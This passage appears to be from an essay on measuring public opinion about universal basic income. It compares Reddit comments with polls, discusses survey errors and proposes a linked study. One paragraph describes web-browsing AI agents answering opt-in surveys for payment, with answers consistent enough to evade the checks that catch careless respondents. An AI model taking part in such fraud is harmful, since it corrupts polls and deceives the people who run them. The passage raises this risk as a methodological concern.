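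The method would probably do worse on UBI. Cerina could use each state's previous results and each user's likely past vote, which predict the next vote well, but Americans have never voted nationally on basic income. Most users have also never mentioned it, so a model would have to predict their views from posts about other things, and might, for example, label everyone who sounds left-wing a supporter. Cerina's approach to collecting data is still useful, because half of the search effort went into trending topics to find people who rarely discuss politics, whereas the Reddit study found only people who had already brought up UBI.

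*Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) also reports a link between retweeting patterns in each state and the 2020 election results. Its authors describe such data as a complement to surveys. Like Cerina's test, the study concerns a choice between two parties that most voters know well, whereas many people have no firm opinion of UBI.

Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure*, compared 978,050 users of X with 1,417 French respondents to the 2023 European Social Survey on eight issues. They estimated the X users' positions from the members of parliament those users followed. The two groups were similar on European integration and distrust of politicians. On reducing income differences, an issue closer to UBI, survey respondents were clearly in favour, while X users were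 more moderate. How well a site's users represent the public can therefore vary by issue, so a good match on voting is weak evidence of a good match on UBI.

More active users were also more polarised and less representative. The users with the most exposure were closer to the general public, because most very active users had few followers. This is another reason not to count every comment equally, as Kim and colleagues did for UBI. However, the French positions are based on whom people follow, not what they write, so the finding may not apply to Reddit comments.

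### Comparing the UBI results

#### Levels

Reddit comments were more favourable to UBI than American polls. The average stance in the comments stayed between +20 and +50 percentage points. Net support in the American polls of 2017 to 2020 ranged from −14 points in Gallup's 2019 survey to about +20 in Pew's first survey, which described robots taking over many jobs.

Part of the gap may come from users outside the United States. If 57% of commenters lived abroad, as Reddit's visitors did in late 2025, and shared the views Gallup found in Britain and Canada, combining those views with Gallup's American result would give net support of about +24. That is within the Reddit range, even if supporters were no more likely to comment than opponents. If the foreign users instead resembled the British public in YouGov's 2022 poll, net support would be only about +5. It is not known where the commenters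 lived, but several of the busiest forums for UBI were mainly about American politics.

The scales also differ, since a firm opponent who asks a factual question counts as neutral on Reddit but as an opponent in a poll.

#### Direction

None of the American polls described earlier repeated the same question in the same way between 2014 and 2022, so they cannot confirm the fall and recovery in the Reddit average. Gallup's figure dropped by five points between 2017 and 2019, while the Reddit average was falling, but Gallup had switched from mail to the web. Two polls also give only one change, which would match the direction on Reddit about half the time by chance. YouGov's British figures for 2022 and 2024 are more comparable with each other, but the Reddit data end in June 2022.

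A yearly survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people could have shown whether public opinion moved nearly as much as the Reddit average, which varied by up to 30 points. With samples of that size, the margin of error for a change in net support between two years is about nine points. Yearly surveys could not have shown whether public opinion changed direction in the same quarter as the Reddit average.

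#### Differences between groups

Survey results and online comments match most closely on income. In surveys, people with lower incomes support UBI more, and on Reddit, support rose most after 2019 in the least affluent communities. However, the Reddit result compares communities rather than individuals.

Other groups are harder to compare. Kim and colleagues cite survey research in which younger people were more favourable to UBI, and found that newer Reddit users were less favourable. These results do not conflict, because how long someone has used Reddit does not show how old they are. No one has compared surveys and online comments on the most relevant difference, between people who fear losing their jobs to automation and people who don't.

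### How surveys go wrong

Surveys can also be inaccurate. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Some people who answer surveys for money probably agree with every statement to finish sooner. If 45% of the public supported UBI and one respondent in ten said yes to everything, a poll would report 50.5% support.

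AI agents could cause a similar error. An agent that can browse the web can fill in questionnaires, so one person could use several to collect payments from opt-in panels. Their answers might be consistent enough to pass the checks that catch careless respondents. Panels that recruit by random invitation are better protected because outsiders can't sign up, but a member could still let an agent answer. The effect on a UBI poll would depend on whether the agents' answers favored or opposed UBI, and weighting wouldn't remove the effect if the agents also gave a plausible age and education.

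Many people also form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one. Roser compared five probability surveys about AI and found that wording mattered, partly because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered (37% did in Pew's survey). Still, in all five, more people had negative views than positive ones. American polls on UBI are less consistent, and even Pew's polls have found majorities both for and against it.

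Low response rates, such as the 29% in Pew's 2025 survey, cause little error if willingness to answer has little to do with the topic. If support for UBI is 45%, and 30% of supporters and 28% of opponents answer a general survey, the survey will show 46.7% support, which is less than two points too high. In the earlier example of unequal commenting rates, the error was 26 points.

Pollsters can also investigate their errors in ways that people who study comments cannot. They know how many people they invited, can compare those who answered at once with those who needed reminders, and can randomly vary the wording of questions. Comments leave no record of the people who read the discussion and said nothing. But surveys can collect answers from people who have never thought about UBI, who are unlikely to write comments about it.

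Surveys can measure how Reddit users' views differ from other people's. Gallup and the Charles F. Kettering Foundation surveyed more than 20,000 Americans and found that regular Reddit users were often more negative than others on social attitudes related to democracy. Adding a question about UBI to such a survey would show how far Reddit users, including those who never comment, differ from everyone else on that issue.

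### What comments are good for

Li (2026), a survey researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that social media is a measure of political expression, with its own strengths and conditions for use, rather than a flawed substitute for surveys. Participation is selective and depends on events, and sites from Bluesky to Truth Social have different users. Li's approach is sensible for the UBI comments because what people choose to say in public matters for politics even when it does not match what most people think.

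Comments are especially useful for finding arguments, such as the objection that landlords would absorb the payment through higher rents. A pollster can then ask a random sample whether they agree, to estimate how many people share the objection. Comments also show which terms people use. Someone who writes "AI dividend" may want the same policy as someone who writes "basic income", and a survey experiment could test whether the name changes support.

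Comments are dated, so they show to the day when people pay attention to an issue. A researcher could count UBI comments before and after a large company announces layoffs and find a change that a yearly poll would miss. A jump would mean that more people were discussing UBI, but it wouldn't show whether more people wanted it.

Posts against data centres received higher scores and more comments than posts in favour, but the share of votes that were positive was about the same for both. Koyama and colleagues therefore conclude that opposing posts attracted more attention, not that readers were more hostile to posts in favour.

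Comments also record arguments within a community. Members of r/BasicIncome, for example, may disagree about whether UBI should replace disability benefits. A poll of 1,000 adults would include too few of these committed supporters for researchers to study the dispute.

A collection of online comments, however large, cannot by itself show what share of a population favours UBI. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (Abbonato, 2024) nonetheless calls an analysis of European tweets about new technologies an "unsolicited public opinion poll". The collection started from tweets by the official accounts of leading newspapers, so editors influenced which subjects it covered. The analysis also measured the sentiment of the tweets rather than their stance.

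### A study that would join the two

Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* (2023) describes a model that uses surveys to estimate who takes part in a Twitter debate, such as the one on gun control. The model starts from the opinions in the debate, uses surveys on the same topic to estimate which mix of people could have produced them, and compares this mix with the site's actual users. For UBI, a more direct approach would be to ask commenters the same survey question as everyone else.

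The obvious way to compare online comments with survey answers is to survey a random sample and ask for permission to read respondents' Reddit comments. *Who consents to sharing their tweets with researchers?*, by Gaughan, Cernat and colleagues, suggests how many would agree. In six election surveys in five countries, 29% of 26,756 respondents used X, and 71% of those users consented. In the United States, consent fell from 73% in 2020 to 64% in 2024. People who consented were on average younger, less worried about privacy and more likely to post about politics.

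A random sample would contain very few people who write about UBI. Of 10,000 American adults, about 2,500 would use Reddit, and 1,600 of these would share their accounts if they were as willing as X users were in 2024. Even if 1% had written about UBI, that would leave 16 people. The study therefore needs a second sample, drawn from accounts that have commented on the policy:

1. Survey 10,000 randomly selected adults about UBI. A random half first read that AI may replace many jobs, and the other half get the same question without that sentence. The margin of error for the difference is about two points.
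2. Ask everyone whether they use Reddit and have written about UBI there. Request access to accounts only at the end, so that the request cannot affect the other answers.
3. Invite 10,000 randomly chosen accounts that commented on UBI in the past year to take the same survey. If 10% answer and half of those live in the United States, this gives 500 American commenters.
4. Have two people label one random UBI comment from each account that answered, and from 1,000 that did not, without seeing any survey answers.

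Labelling comments from people who took the survey and people who refused would show whether supporters of basic income were more willing to respond, and the researchers could then weight the answers to correct for this. Pollsters can rarely do so, because they seldom know the opinions of people who refuse. Asking respondents for their account names may also introduce errors, since they could mistype a name or give someone else's. Appel and Haas (2024), in *@Who?*, say that such studies typically ignore this problem.

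The study would divide the gap between comments and public opinion into parts. The percentages below are invented and exclude people and comments without a clear position.

| What the researchers measure | Share supporting UBI | Reason for the difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers of all adults | 45% | |
| Survey answers of Reddit users | 49% | Who uses Reddit |
| Survey answers of people who comment on UBI | 64% | Who chooses to comment |
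| One comment from each of these people | 70% | What people are willing to write, and readers' mistakes |
| All their comments | 79% | Supporters write more comments each |

In this example, choosing to comment accounts for 15 of the 34 points. Researchers could use comments to estimate public opinion between polls if repeated surveys showed that these differences stayed stable, but not if the differences changed whenever a candidate or a wave of layoffs drew new people into the discussion.

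Randomly varying whether the survey question mentions AI would also help interpret comments about automation. Suppose mentioning AI raises support by 3 points in the survey, but comments that mention automation are 20 points more supportive than other comments. Most of that 20-point gap would then probably come from who brings up automation, rather than from how persuasive the argument is.

Privacy would be a serious obstacle, because many people use Reddit expecting to be anonymous. Joseph and colleagues labelled the tweets themselves instead of showing them to paid workers, and did not release the survey data. A UBI study would need similar precautions, particularly if people had written about losing a job or living on benefits.
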